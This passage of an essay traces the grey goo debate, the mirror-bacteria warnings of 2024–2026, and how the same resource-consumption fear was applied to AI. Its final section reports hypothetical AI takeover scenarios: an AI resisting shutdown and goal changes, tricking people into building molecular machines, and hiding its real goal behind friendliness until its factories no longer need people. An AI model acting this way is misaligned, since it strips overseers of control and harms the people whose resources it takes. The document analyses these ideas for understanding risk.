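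Replication had entered the subject because molecules are so small. Even at a billion atoms a second, the speed Smalley assumed for his imaginary nanobot, one machine would need 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon. Making a useful amount of product therefore takes an enormous number of machines, and in 1986 Drexler had assumed that the machines would reach that number by copying themselves, as cells do. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) traced this assumption to his earliest paper, from 1981, which took living cells as its model.

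Phoenix and Drexler compared their alternative to a blacksmith's shop. With a hammer, an anvil and tongs, a smith can make another hammer, anvil and tongs, so the number of smithies can double again and again. But a smithy does not spread by itself, because a smith has to supply the skill and the iron each time. Phoenix and Drexler called equipment of this kind autoproductive. In their version, a computer outside the machine provides the skill as a stream of instructions. Rincon (2004) reported in *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'* that they expected this arrangement to be simpler and more efficient.

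In theory, nanofactories could multiply as fast as runaway replicators. If every factory made one copy of itself a day, one factory would become a billion in a month. Some readers missed this, including the ETC Group, which told its members that the new factories would have no self-replicating capability. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, had concluded that his design should be able to duplicate itself. Unlike a runaway replicator, however, a factory would be copied only if somebody ordered the copy and paid for the materials.

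They next considered what raw material such machinery could use. A fabricator that places a million molecules a second needs the same molecule, in the same orientation, every time. Living matter is a wet mixture of thousands of different molecules, so a machine that consumed it would first have to take it apart and sort it. Bacteria devote roughly a third of their genes to this kind of work. A factory's owner can buy a purified chemical instead and leave the equipment for breaking down and sorting biomass out of the design. This is a good reason for a manufacturer not to use biomass, but a weaker argument against the simpler machines that worried Freitas in the near term, which would consume a single abundant material such as the rubber in tyres.

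A machine operating outdoors would also have to carry parts that a factory can share or do without, which add weight without adding output. Drexler's 1986 replicators each had their own blueprint and a computer to read it, whereas a single computer can direct all the arms in a factory. Each machine would also need its own casing. Walls 50 nanometres thick would take up 27% of the volume of a machine one micrometre across, while walls a millimetre thick would take up only 3% of a factory 20 centimetres across. Mobility would add motors, fuel and some means of steering. To build something large together, free-floating machines would first have to find one another and then hold still.

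Without these burdens, the machines are fixed in place inside something fairly large. The smallest ones join molecules into tiny blocks, conveyors pass the blocks to bigger machines that join them into bigger blocks, and so on until the product is big enough to pick up. Drexler had published such a design in 1992. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, ten stages of increasingly large machines would turn a solution of small molecules into an object weighing about a kilogram in about an hour. If each arm handles a million atoms a second, this takes around 14 thousand trillion arms, which would together weigh only about a gram if each were the size of the arm Drexler designed on paper.

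An arm taken out of the factory does nothing. The Institute of Physics' press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), compared it to a light bulb pulled from its socket. The early machines that engineers would build on the way to such a factory would also be tools that cannot work alone. If so, no stage of the work would involve a machine that could escape and multiply, and Joy's fear of a laboratory accident would have little basis.

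### Five capabilities

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made the same point in a list, which Freitas and Merkle reprint. According to the list, grey goo would need five capabilities in one small package, and a nanofactory has only one of them in full.

| Capability | What a grey goo machine would need | What a nanofactory has |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | A way to travel through the environment | None |
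| Shell | A thin barrier against varied chemicals and ultraviolet light | One case around the whole factory |
| Control | Complete blueprints and computers to read them, inside every machine | Instructions from outside |
| Metabolism | Machinery to break random chemicals down into simple feedstock | Purified feedstock that people supply |
| Fabrication | Machinery to turn feedstock into more machines | Many tiny fabricators, inert when unplugged |

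From this, the Center concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo by accident. Nobody is going to combine all five in one microscopic device by mistake. But useful products might combine some of them. A machine for cleaning up oil spills would need to travel, survive outdoors and break down oil, which is three of the five. If its makers later wanted it to carry its own program, only fabrication would be missing. Adding fabrication would still be deliberate, but it would be a much smaller step than starting from a desktop factory, and the people taking it might not think of what they were making as grey goo.

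### What Drexler withdrew and what he kept

The newspapers treated the paper as a recantation. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Civilisation safe as nanobot threat fades", and *The Scotsman* reported that the "destruction theorist" had changed tack. Drexler had retracted less than that. He no longer thought that molecular manufacturing needed small self-copying machines, or that an accident with them deserved much attention. His 1986 warning that we cannot afford "certain kinds of accidents" no longer applied, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology suggested instead that people cannot afford "criminally irresponsible misuse of powerful technologies".

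Drexler still thought grey goo was physically possible. He told the BBC that runaway replication "is well within the realm of physical law", and chemists who denied this still annoyed him. His change of mind had also been gradual. His 1992 design was already a factory, and by his own account people studying the subject had begun discarding small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. What was new in 2004 was mainly that he publicized this view, in a physics journal and with a press release.

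He and Phoenix also argued for a ban on building "anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine", calling it both possible and right. Such a ban went further than the voluntary rules of the Foresight Guidelines. Freitas had proposed a moratorium on the same class of machines four years earlier.

Above all, they thought that people were worrying about the wrong thing. A cheap factory that could copy itself could also make weapons in unprecedented quantities, and the weapons would not need to replicate. Such a weapon would be easier to design than a replicator. It might also destroy faster and be harder to find, and governments have always paid for weapons. A billion factories each making a kilogram an hour would produce a million tonnes an hour of whatever their owners chose, for as long as the owners could supply feedstock and power.

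The ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) pointed out that reporters had almost completely missed this warning. It overstated the point by claiming that, for Phoenix and Drexler, removing replication made the technology more dangerous, when they had only ranked the two dangers. The group also complained that they had said nothing about biology, where researchers were already putting living cells to work and did not need to invent a machine that could copy itself. It called this hazard "green goo". The objection is fair, because the arguments about feedstock, casings and blueprints don't apply to an organism that already has them.

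In an article for Times Higher Education later that June, Drexler wrote that he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. In 1986 he had feared that readers would be so taken with cures for cancer and the end of fossil fuels that they would ignore the downsides, so he had sketched a worst case. He regretted the alliterative name "grey goo", and wrote that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention.

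Drexler also wished he had described desktop factories sooner, because people might then have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of swarms of nanobugs. He had not expected the swarms to take over the popular image of the field. He had expected even less that researchers who wanted to distance themselves from the swarms would declare his whole proposal impossible, as he understood Smalley to have done.

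He may be right about the name, though a novelist could have done plenty with chapter 11 under a duller one.

### Who might build one anyway

If Smalley's argument had been correct, nobody could have built self-replicating nanobots. Drexler's argument is about incentives, a kind of argument he later applied to AI, and it applies only to people who want the things a factory is good at making.

The argument is convincing for businesses. A company that sells goods has no reason to release a machine that gives them away, and some companies have worked to prevent copying. Phillips (2003), in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, recalls the "terminator" technology for making genetically modified seeds sterile, which Monsanto dropped after a campaign by the ETC Group under its earlier name. Seeds copy themselves about as conveniently as any product can, but the seller still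 wanted customers to keep buying them.

Phoenix and Drexler's argument that nobody would have a good reason to combine foraging with self-copying is weaker where nobody can deliver purified feedstock. Shortly before their paper came out, a study for a NASA institute, with Freitas as a consultant, concluded that self-replicating systems of machine modules were possible. Dyson had wanted such machines on the Moon and the asteroids, where they would be useful because they could build from local rock. A replicator designed for the Moon would not do well in a forest, but its existence would mean that a respectable organisation had found such a reason.

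Hobbyists are a harder case. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, whose research director had just written that there was little incentive to build replicators, listed irresponsible hobbyists among the possible sources of grey goo, noting that people write and release computer viruses for no gain. Freitas and Merkle add a story from the journalist Clive Thompson, who visited an Austrian programmer in early 2004. The programmer had put a virus-making program on his website and said it was for educational purposes. Thompson typed in a name, answered yes to questions such as whether the virus should erase the hard drive, and got a three-kilobyte virus.

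Thompson could not have written the virus, and the programmer said he did not want anyone to spread one. An outbreak needs only a skilled person to publish a design and a malicious person to run it. Drexler said that building a runaway replicator would take "great difficulty", which is reassuring about the first person to design one but much less so about people who later download the design. Computers were already common when viruses spread, and nanofactories are supposed to become common desktop machines too.

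The Center saw only limited value in grey goo for terrorists but thought it could serve for blackmail, since clearing up a single outbreak would be expensive. Blackmailers, and some states, would not care that the machine is an inefficient way to make things. The Center saw essentially no military value in grey goo, because generals want weapons that hit the enemy and then stop. Yet the secret Soviet programme that continued after the 1972 treaty worked on smallpox, which spreads from person to person and could have spread back to the Soviet population. Smallpox already existed, so it was far cheaper to obtain than a designed replicator would be, but the programme shows that a government can want a weapon that multiplies and that it could not fully control.

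Freitas and Merkle replied to the paper that even if free-range replicators are "undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary", a phrase they put in quotation marks, it does not follow that nobody can or will build them. Phoenix and Drexler partly agreed, since they asked for a ban, which would be pointless if nobody wanted to build replicators. The remaining difference was one of emphasis. Phoenix and Drexler saw runaway replication as a distant issue that got in the way of arms control. Freitas and Merkle wanted monitoring and defences in place ahead of time, because a small criminal minority eventually gets hold of most banned things. Joy, who had once called for people to give up the research, had moved towards Freitas and Merkle's view by late 2003, when he said it was necessary "to give the good guys a head start".

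Much then depends on who controls the factories. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed large, self-contained, centrally controlled factories, which they thought people could use widely without inherent danger. If the controls held, they would stop most hobbyists from building replicators, along with blackmailers who could not get round them. They would not stop a government that ran its own factories. Someone would also have to decide which designs a factory may build, because a machine that makes a laptop from one file could make replicator parts from another.

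## Self-replicators since 2004: slow nanotechnology and the warning about mirror bacteria

Drexler and Smalley had disagreed about whether molecular manufacturing could work, and the 2003 US nanotechnology law ordered a study of its feasibility. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published the study in 2006 as part of *A Matter of Size*, a review of the national nanotechnology programme. The committee accepted that theorists could calculate how Drexler's machines might perform, but found that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of real machines. Unlike Smalley, who had said "never", the committee did not rule out molecular manufacturing, and it recommended funding researchers who could tie their models to experiments.

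In 2015 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed the risks of what it called atomically precise manufacturing. It found that there was still little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it, or when anyone might do so. The risks it thought a donor might work on were mainly military, and Phoenix and Drexler had also ranked military risks highest.

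Chemists have built working molecular machines, but they are very slow. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a molecular track, picks up amino acids and joins them in order, as a ribosome does. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, nearly a million times longer than a ribosome takes. Drexler's assembler was supposed to be much faster than a ribosome.

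In 2024 Drexler argued that artificial intelligence had reopened the path. His first paper, in 1981, proposed proteins as the parts for early molecular machines, but for decades hardly anyone could design a protein that folded into a chosen shape. AI tools now do this routinely, which largely removes that obstacle, and half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry went to David Baker for protein design. But designed proteins are only parts, and they mostly work in water, under the conditions Jones described. Somebody would still have to build a machine from them that places reactive molecules on command, and then use it to make a better one.

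As of 2026, nobody has built an assembler, a nanofactory or a free-range replicator from nonbiological parts. The nearest thing to a new kind of replicator came from biology. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard and colleagues reported that swimming clusters of frog cells swept loose cells into piles, which grew into new clusters that could do the same. The process needed a dish stocked with loose frog cells and died out after a few generations.

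### Life in the mirror

The replicator that scientists now fear most is also a living thing, the hypothetical mirror bacterium. Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, every chiral molecule would have the opposite form. Evolution cannot produce such a bacterium, because it would have to reverse all of a cell's chiral molecules at once.

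The idea of mirror life was popular at first. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a self-contained system that would not affect the rest of nature. Industry could use mirror microbes without worrying about viruses infecting them.

In December 2024 Church was one of 38 scientists who called for nobody to make mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first, and that some had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages. The isolation of mirror cells from ordinary life had looked like a safety feature, but it was now considered a hazard, because if mirror cells cannot infect or eat ordinary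 life in the usual ways, ordinary life may be unable to infect or eat them.

Cooper and Sweere (2026) note in their review *Microbial Primer* that nobody has yet assembled a living cell from its parts in either chirality. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that creating a mirror bacterium would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives the same range of years.

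### Viruses, grazers and immune systems

Viruses called phages are the most common cause of death among bacteria. A phage reproduces by getting its genes into a bacterium, where the cell's machinery reads them. Because a mirror bacterium's machinery could not read those genes, Adamala and colleagues expect mirror bacteria to be completely resistant to natural phages. Single-celled grazers might still swallow mirror bacteria but might not digest them well, because their enzymes fit molecules of ordinary chirality. Most antibiotics that microbes use against one another would probably fail for similar reasons.

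The immune system depends on the same kind of fit. Its first line of defence has receptors that recognise common bacterial molecules, nearly all of which are chiral. The second line, which includes antibodies, needs a signal from the first, and it needs immune cells to cut bacterial proteins into fragments and display them. Experiments support this part of the argument, since enzymes have trouble cutting mirror proteins and these proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies.

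Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and healthy people clear them without noticing. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would instead keep multiplying, in animals and plants as well as people. They would not need toxins to do harm, because bacteria growing unchecked in the blood or organs can kill by their numbers.

Some immune defences do not depend on chirality. Cooper and Sweere point out that immune cells swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres without recognising them, and that the reactive oxygen these cells release would also damage a mirror cell. Whether such defences would be enough depends on how the parts of the immune system are connected. If they work in parallel, the intact parts could compensate for the others, but if each step needs the one before, a single failure could disable the whole response. Cooper and Sweere compare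 this with two inherited disorders that each disable one part of the system. Both cause severe infections early in life, and at least 40% of patients die despite aggressive treatment. The comparison is imperfect because people with these disorders face germs that have evolved to infect humans, while a mirror bacterium would have lost the specialised tools for doing so.

The warning about mirror bacteria rests on better evidence than anyone had for grey goo. Chemists have made mirror molecules for decades, so researchers can test many steps of the argument without building the organism. But they cannot use these molecules to test how a whole mirror cell would fare in a body or in soil.

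### Food, deaths and the chance of spreading

Drexler and Phoenix argued in 2004 that living matter is a terrible raw material for a machine. A mirror bacterium would inherit the chemistry that bacteria already use to live on such matter. Its narrower difficulty would be that most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for it.

Some nutrients are achiral, meaning they have no handedness, and a mirror bacterium could use them as well as any other cell. Bacteria can take in nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur in achiral forms, so carbon would be the limiting nutrient. Glycerol and many fatty acids are also achiral, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on some achiral compounds alone. According to the technical report, quoted in IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life*, mirror bacteria "would grow at the same rates on achiral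 nutrients". Achiral nutrients are only part of the food available in the wild, so Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to grow more slowly there than their natural competitors, at least until they evolve a broader diet.

Adamala and colleagues estimated spread by comparing births with deaths, and did not produce a timetable like Freitas's. A mirror population would expand wherever its losses to predators and immune systems, compared with those of ordinary bacteria, fell by more than its growth did. The technical report's chapter on this question found invasion plausible in many settings, including most of the species-rich ones and those that matter most to people.

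The main challenge came in 2026 from Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a set of mathematical models. One of the simplest shows where the disagreement lies. Ordinary cells compete for a single nutrient, take it up at a rate α_n and die at a rate δ_n. They multiply until they have drawn the nutrient down to the level where births just balance deaths, which is δ_n/α_n. A few mirror cells, with rates α_m and δ_m, then arrive. They can increase only if

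α_m/δ_m > α_n/δ_n

If the mirror cells take up the nutrient 40% as fast as the ordinary ones, they need a death rate below 40% of the ordinary rate.

A second model has three kinds of food: achiral, natural-handed and mirror-handed. In the paper's examples, a tenth of the matter from dead cells becomes achiral food, and mirror cells use natural-handed food half as well as ordinary cells do. With these values, under the paper's formula, mirror cells spread if their death rate is less than 55% of that of ordinary cells. If they could use no natural-handed food, the threshold would be 10%. In another model, where a flow of water washes out both kinds of cell at the same rate, ordinary cells always outcompete mirror cells.

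The first published abstract of *Ecological constraints to mirror life* concluded that mirror life was "highly unlikely" to become widely established. A later abstract dropped that sentence and claimed only that mirror life "might face severe limitations". *Would mirror life really threaten our own?*, a column in Chemistry World, brought the sceptical case to a wider audience, reporting that natural cells would outcompete mirror ones in the wild.

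In July 2026 six of the technical report's authors replied in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They largely accepted the equations, but objected that the models in which mirror cells always fail assume that mirror and ordinary cells die equally fast. Invasion becomes possible when the models include predators or microbial warfare that mainly kill ordinary cells. They argued that such killing is often the main cause of death in surface waters, living soils and the bodies of hosts.

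They were also unpersuaded by the preprint's appeal to the absence of any alternative form of life on Earth. That absence could mean that mirror life cannot compete, but it could equally mean that evolution never had a way to produce mirror life.

Agashe and colleagues make the stronger case about what the models show, because under the inequality a large enough drop in deaths can outweigh poor feeding. Finding out how often that happens would require measuring, place by place, what share of bacterial deaths depends on handedness and how well an ordinary bacterium grows on the food a mirror one could use. The second measurement is possible now. Cooper and Sweere suggest growing natural bacteria on mirror nutrients, so that they face the same feeding problem a mirror cell would face in nature.

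### Reviews, meetings and proposed limits

Adamala and colleagues asked for a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They wanted funders to refuse such work and governments to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on mirror molecules in general, some of which may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

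Most of the later warnings came from people linked to the first one. Cooper signed it, for example, and Sweere works for a fund that organises discussions of the subject. An outside check is therefore stronger evidence. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy institute.

Scientists then met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed limits on gene-splicing in 1975, and in Manchester in September 2025. The US National Academies held a workshop the same month. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post from that month, describes the meetings as attempts to settle where to draw red lines. By then there was little argument about the organism itself. The synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it is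 a very bad idea, a remark repeated in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Scientists disagreed about how much of the research leading up to it should also stop. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, asked in the title of a *Nature* commentary whether mirror-image molecular biology should be stopped altogether.

Official bodies have since taken up the question. *Mirror Life*, a policy brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to define red lines, and the World Health Organization has published *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*. But the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) found that no international framework yet covers technologies that blur the line between living and non-living systems.

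### Mirror bacteria compared with grey goo

| | Grey goo machine | Mirror bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Nearly all living matter, after breaking it down and sorting it | Achiral nutrients, plus whatever handed ones it can use |
| Copying time | 100 seconds in Freitas's main case | About 20 minutes at best, probably much longer outdoors |
| Natural checks | Waste heat, scarce elements | Poor food and competitors; few predators or diseases |
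| First sign | Heat | Illness, or a special test |
| Who might want one | Vandals, blackmailers | Curious researchers, or a state that thinks it can control the result |

A mirror bacterium would be slower than grey goo and could feed on less, but it would start with advantages no machine has. Any bacterium already combines the five capabilities that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought nobody would put into one tiny machine by accident. Joy's fear of a simple laboratory accident was a weak argument against desktop factories, but it applies directly to a flask of mirror cells.

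Mirror bacteria would also need to grow far less than grey goo to do their damage. McCluskey's objection to Freitas's heat limit is even stronger here, because an infection can kill a forest or a herd while consuming only a little of it. Scientific American's *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them* describes a hypothetical case in which an infected scientist's cat carries the bacteria into the garden, where worms and insects pick them up, beginning "exponential and irreversible growth".

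Freitas's satellites would not detect mirror bacteria. At 48 megajoules for each kilogram of new *E. coli*, bacteria dividing every 20 minutes would give off at most about 28 kilowatts per kilogram, compared with 1,000 kilowatts for his machines. About 360 kilograms would have to grow at that rate in one spot to look like a small wildfire, and mirror bacteria would be scattered through soil, water and bodies. Ordinary DNA tests would also miss them, because the tests use natural enzymes that cannot copy mirror DNA.

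Mirror bacteria should, however, be easier to recognise than a nanomachine among dust grains, because natural life makes no mirror DNA and finding it outdoors would be strong evidence of a leak. Mirror DNA also lasts. In one experiment that Cooper and Sweere describe, researchers could still read a mirror DNA label in pond water after a year, while an ordinary one lasted a day. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (2026) proposes a test based on light. Chiral molecules can emit slightly more light that twists one way than the other, and their mirror images reverse the difference. Nobody yet uses such a test routinely, and any test would detect a leak only if samplers were in the right place.

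The safeguards in the Foresight Guidelines also work less well on a living cell. The nearest equivalent to the vitamin architecture is making the bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient. Adamala and colleagues accept that several such dependencies would make escape less likely, but warn that evolution or human error could undo them and that anyone able to engineer the cell could remove them. Bacteria also lack the encrypted blueprint that the Guidelines called for.

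Defences after a release also look weak. People could take certain existing antibiotics that are not chiral, but these normally work together with the immune system, which might not respond to mirror bacteria. Engineers might make mirror phages. According to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks in the news site The Debrief, these could reduce the bacteria's numbers, but there is "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm. A specialist predator starves as its prey becomes scarce, so it rarely eliminates its prey over a large area. Pla-Mauri and colleagues add that spreading antibiotics in the environment could backfire by killing the ordinary bacteria that compete with the mirror ones. Nobody has anything like Freitas's stockpiled defenders to use against bacteria in every soil and animal.

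In both cases, people raised the alarm before the machines or bacteria existed and asked for a ban on one dangerous design, but not on the surrounding research. The main difference is who supported the ban. Smalley, the best-known chemist in the grey goo dispute, thought the machines were impossible, while several people who had wanted to make mirror bacteria support the ban on them.

Drexler's argument from incentives also applies to mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues think that the benefits are small and that drug makers can produce mirror molecules in other ways, so there is little commercial reason to build the organism. But the argument is weaker than it was for nanomachines, because researchers have motives besides profit. One of the National Academies' hypothetical cases is a mirror microbe that captures carbon dioxide and is supposed to stay biochemically isolated from natural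 ecosystems. That isolation was the original appeal of mirror organisms. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), lists possible builders who reject the warnings, think they can control the risk, or expect a usable weapon.

Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so, and work with China in particular on shared restraint. They doubt that governments could wait and react, because there would be few reliable warning signs and it might already be too late to act after the first successful experiment. The Foresight drafters' objection to bans is weaker while a mirror cell would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require several unsolved steps, because few of those who might ignore a ban could make one alone. The UN board expects in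 its brief that progress will lower the cost and let more people try, so a ban would get harder to enforce the longer governments took to agree on it.

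## The same fear applied to AI that consumes resources

A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because few things could eat or kill it. The fear about AI starts from its ability to plan, which a bacterium lacks. An AI that could design machines, order parts and pay people to assemble them might take the matter and energy that people need without digesting anything or copying itself. The first writers to describe this danger took much of the machinery in their scenarios from Drexler.

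### From paperclips to robot factories

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known example. It imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose well-meaning programmers mistakenly give it the top goal of making paperclips. The superintelligence turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories and then begins doing the same in space. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, because a different goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

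Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly, citing *Engines of Creation*. He also thought superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, because it could help people manage nanotechnology, whereas people who got nanotechnology first would have to survive the risks of both. That advice holds only if the builders can give the AI a safe goal, and his own paperclip example casts doubt on whether they can.

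The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI could be dangerous even with a more sensible goal than making paperclips without limit. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he listed tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. Such a system would try to improve itself, keep its goal from being changed, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His opening example was a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off, and it would gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

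Omohundro's argument applies to systems that behave roughly like rational economic agents with a fixed measure of success. He thought self-improvement would lead almost every advanced AI to behave this way. He argued from theory, since nobody had a self-improving AI to examine in 2008.

In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had complained in 2000 that Freitas's replicators were too passive, published *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The paper describes how an AI with only an internet connection might gain the ability to build physical things. In this scenario, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses payment or trickery to get someone to mix the vials that arrive in the post. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions as sound from a loudspeaker, much like the broadcast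 architecture in the Foresight Guidelines. That machine builds better ones, and the AI has molecular manufacturing in perhaps a week. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would neither hate nor love you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

AI tools now routinely do the first step, predicting how proteins fold and designing new ones to order. Nobody has gone from there to building an assembler, and Yudkowsky gave no calculation to support his estimate of a week.

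In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI converting everything within reach into equipment that serves its goal, with people losing their future as a side effect. He showed that a limited goal might not prevent this. Suppose the goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them, then keeps building instruments to count and recount them, because it can never be perfectly certain of the total and nothing in its goal discourages more checking. It would have a reason to stop if it had to weigh each extra machine against the resources used.

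Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, took the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their version does not involve a careless programmer. They argue that developers train modern AI systems rather than write their goals, so a capable system would probably end up with goals that nobody chose.

Nanotechnology also had a smaller role by then. A commenter on the blog post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* praised the 2025 book for abandoning Yudkowsky's long focus on exotic nanotechnology as the main threat. The post, whose author disclaims expertise in physics, argues that the dispute between Drexler and his critics hardly matters for AI. Even if nanomachines are impossible, robot factories that can build more robot factories would be enough to replace human industry, and few people doubt that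 those are possible.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, these writers' argument runs as follows.

1. Somebody builds an AI that is much better than people at planning, science and engineering.
2. The AI pursues a goal that extra resources always serve a little better.
3. The goal leaves out something that people need, such as breathable air or farmland.
4. Matter, energy and computing power help with almost any goal of this kind, so the AI tries to acquire them.
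5. Production can grow exponentially from a small start, so the AI can acquire them on a very large scale.
6. Nobody manages to stop the AI or change its goal in time.

The conclusion is that the AI takes the matter and energy people depend on, even if it is not hostile and does not copy itself.

Each premise is open to dispute. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives cases where an AI would not try to acquire resources, such as one whose goal is to use as few of them as possible. The tendency therefore depends on the goal, though there would be little demand for an AI designed to do as little as possible. A larger dispute is whether anyone needs to build an AI with an open-ended goal, a question Drexler took up in his later work on AI.

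### Where the replicator and the AI differ

Grey goo needs no intelligence. It follows one fixed recipe that somebody wrote beforehand, so if the recipe calls for sulphur and the sulphur runs out, copying stops. A capable AI would write the recipes itself, and could switch to a design that needs less sulphur.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was reassured by how hard it would be to pack five capabilities into one microscopic machine. An AI could divide those capabilities among lorries, buildings, computers, refineries and factories, all of which already exist. Phoenix and Drexler argued that a factory is a better tool than a swarm, which would give the AI a reason to use factories.

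Both the replicator and the AI would do harm as a side effect, without regard for what they destroy. A replicator that digests a forest cannot distinguish it from a heap of sawdust. An AI with the goal of making paperclips might understand forests very well, including why people value them, but its goal would give that knowledge no weight.

Replicators and the AI have no natural stopping point for different reasons. Each new replicator follows its instructions to copy, which include no check on how many already exist. Philip K. Dick's automatic factories had that flaw. The AI could keep count but would continue because a larger total scores higher. Copying would only be a means to that total, so the AI might build a single enormous factory, or none if it could buy what it needed.

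Grey goo and AI-run factories can both grow exponentially, but at very different speeds. Freitas's replicators copy themselves in 100 seconds. A factory that built another factory in a year would be about 300,000 times slower. People would have years to respond, compared with hours or months for grey goo.

The extra time is less useful if the AI can foresee how people will respond. The satellites Freitas wanted to watch for grey goo would detect the heat of the AI's factories, but nobody would be alarmed, because the factories are supposed to be there. The commenter who praised the 2025 book expected an AI in this position to become everyone's best friend and promote robot factories to investors and governments. People would discover its real goal only once the factories could run without them. This is speculation, but it points to a gap in Freitas's defence, which would detect growth but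 work only if everyone agreed that the growth was an attack.

The AI scenario depends on more conditions than grey goo does. Grey goo requires one unlikely event, that somebody builds a free-range replicator, and what follows depends mostly on chemistry. The AI scenario requires a very capable system, a harmful goal, a workable route to resources and a failure of oversight, all at the same time. However, many companies are trying to build very capable AI, and none is trying to build grey goo.

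### Which of Freitas's limits survive

Freitas's heat limit applies to any machine on the Earth's surface, whatever its design, because the planet can shed heat only by radiation, as the physics blog Do the Math points out. But several of Freitas's other assumptions would not hold for an AI.

A capable AI could improve on the dissipation energy of 100 megajoules per kilogram that he assumed, but only up to a point. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argued that even advanced nanotechnology could have no basic thermodynamic advantage over living cells. Ordinary industry also has limited room for improvement, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* by the physicist Damon Binder.

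Factories that run on sunlight or nuclear power also don't need living matter as fuel, so they could let the planet's surface become far hotter than any living thing could survive, until their own chips and motors failed.

Freitas also treated incoming sunlight as fixed, although he noted that enough machines might change how much of it the Earth reflects. In his heat balance, the machines' 10¹⁶ watts at 285 kelvins equal about 6% of the sunlight. An AI could offset that heat by reflecting another 6% of the sunlight, but plants underneath would then get less light.

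Of Freitas's limits, the one on energy changes most when applied to AI. Living matter holds at most about 10²³ joules, so machines that fed on it would run out. An AI could get much more energy from sunlight and nuclear fuel. Freitas's finding that rock is a poor source of energy applies to a microscopic machine that has to live on the rock it touches, but an AI could run a mine with electricity from somewhere else.

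Scarce elements would limit an AI as well as a replicator, but an AI that can plan could substitute one element for another, reopen an old mine or extract iodine from seawater. A replicator with a fixed recipe can only wait for more of the missing element. Distance would also limit an AI less. Freitas allowed 26 days for machines drifting on the wind to cross the planet, but an AI could use cargo planes or send its designs to a distant factory in seconds.

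These limits do rule out turning the whole Earth into paperclips quickly. Even at one megajoule per kilogram, less than a tenth of the energy needed to make ordinary steel, the process would release 6 × 10³⁰ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, the planet would need 19 million years to shed that heat. With the surface at 1,000 kelvins, it would still need about 7,000 years. However, the living surface is a tiny fraction of the planet, so people would die long before the core was mined.

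### Whether replicators are dangerous without AI

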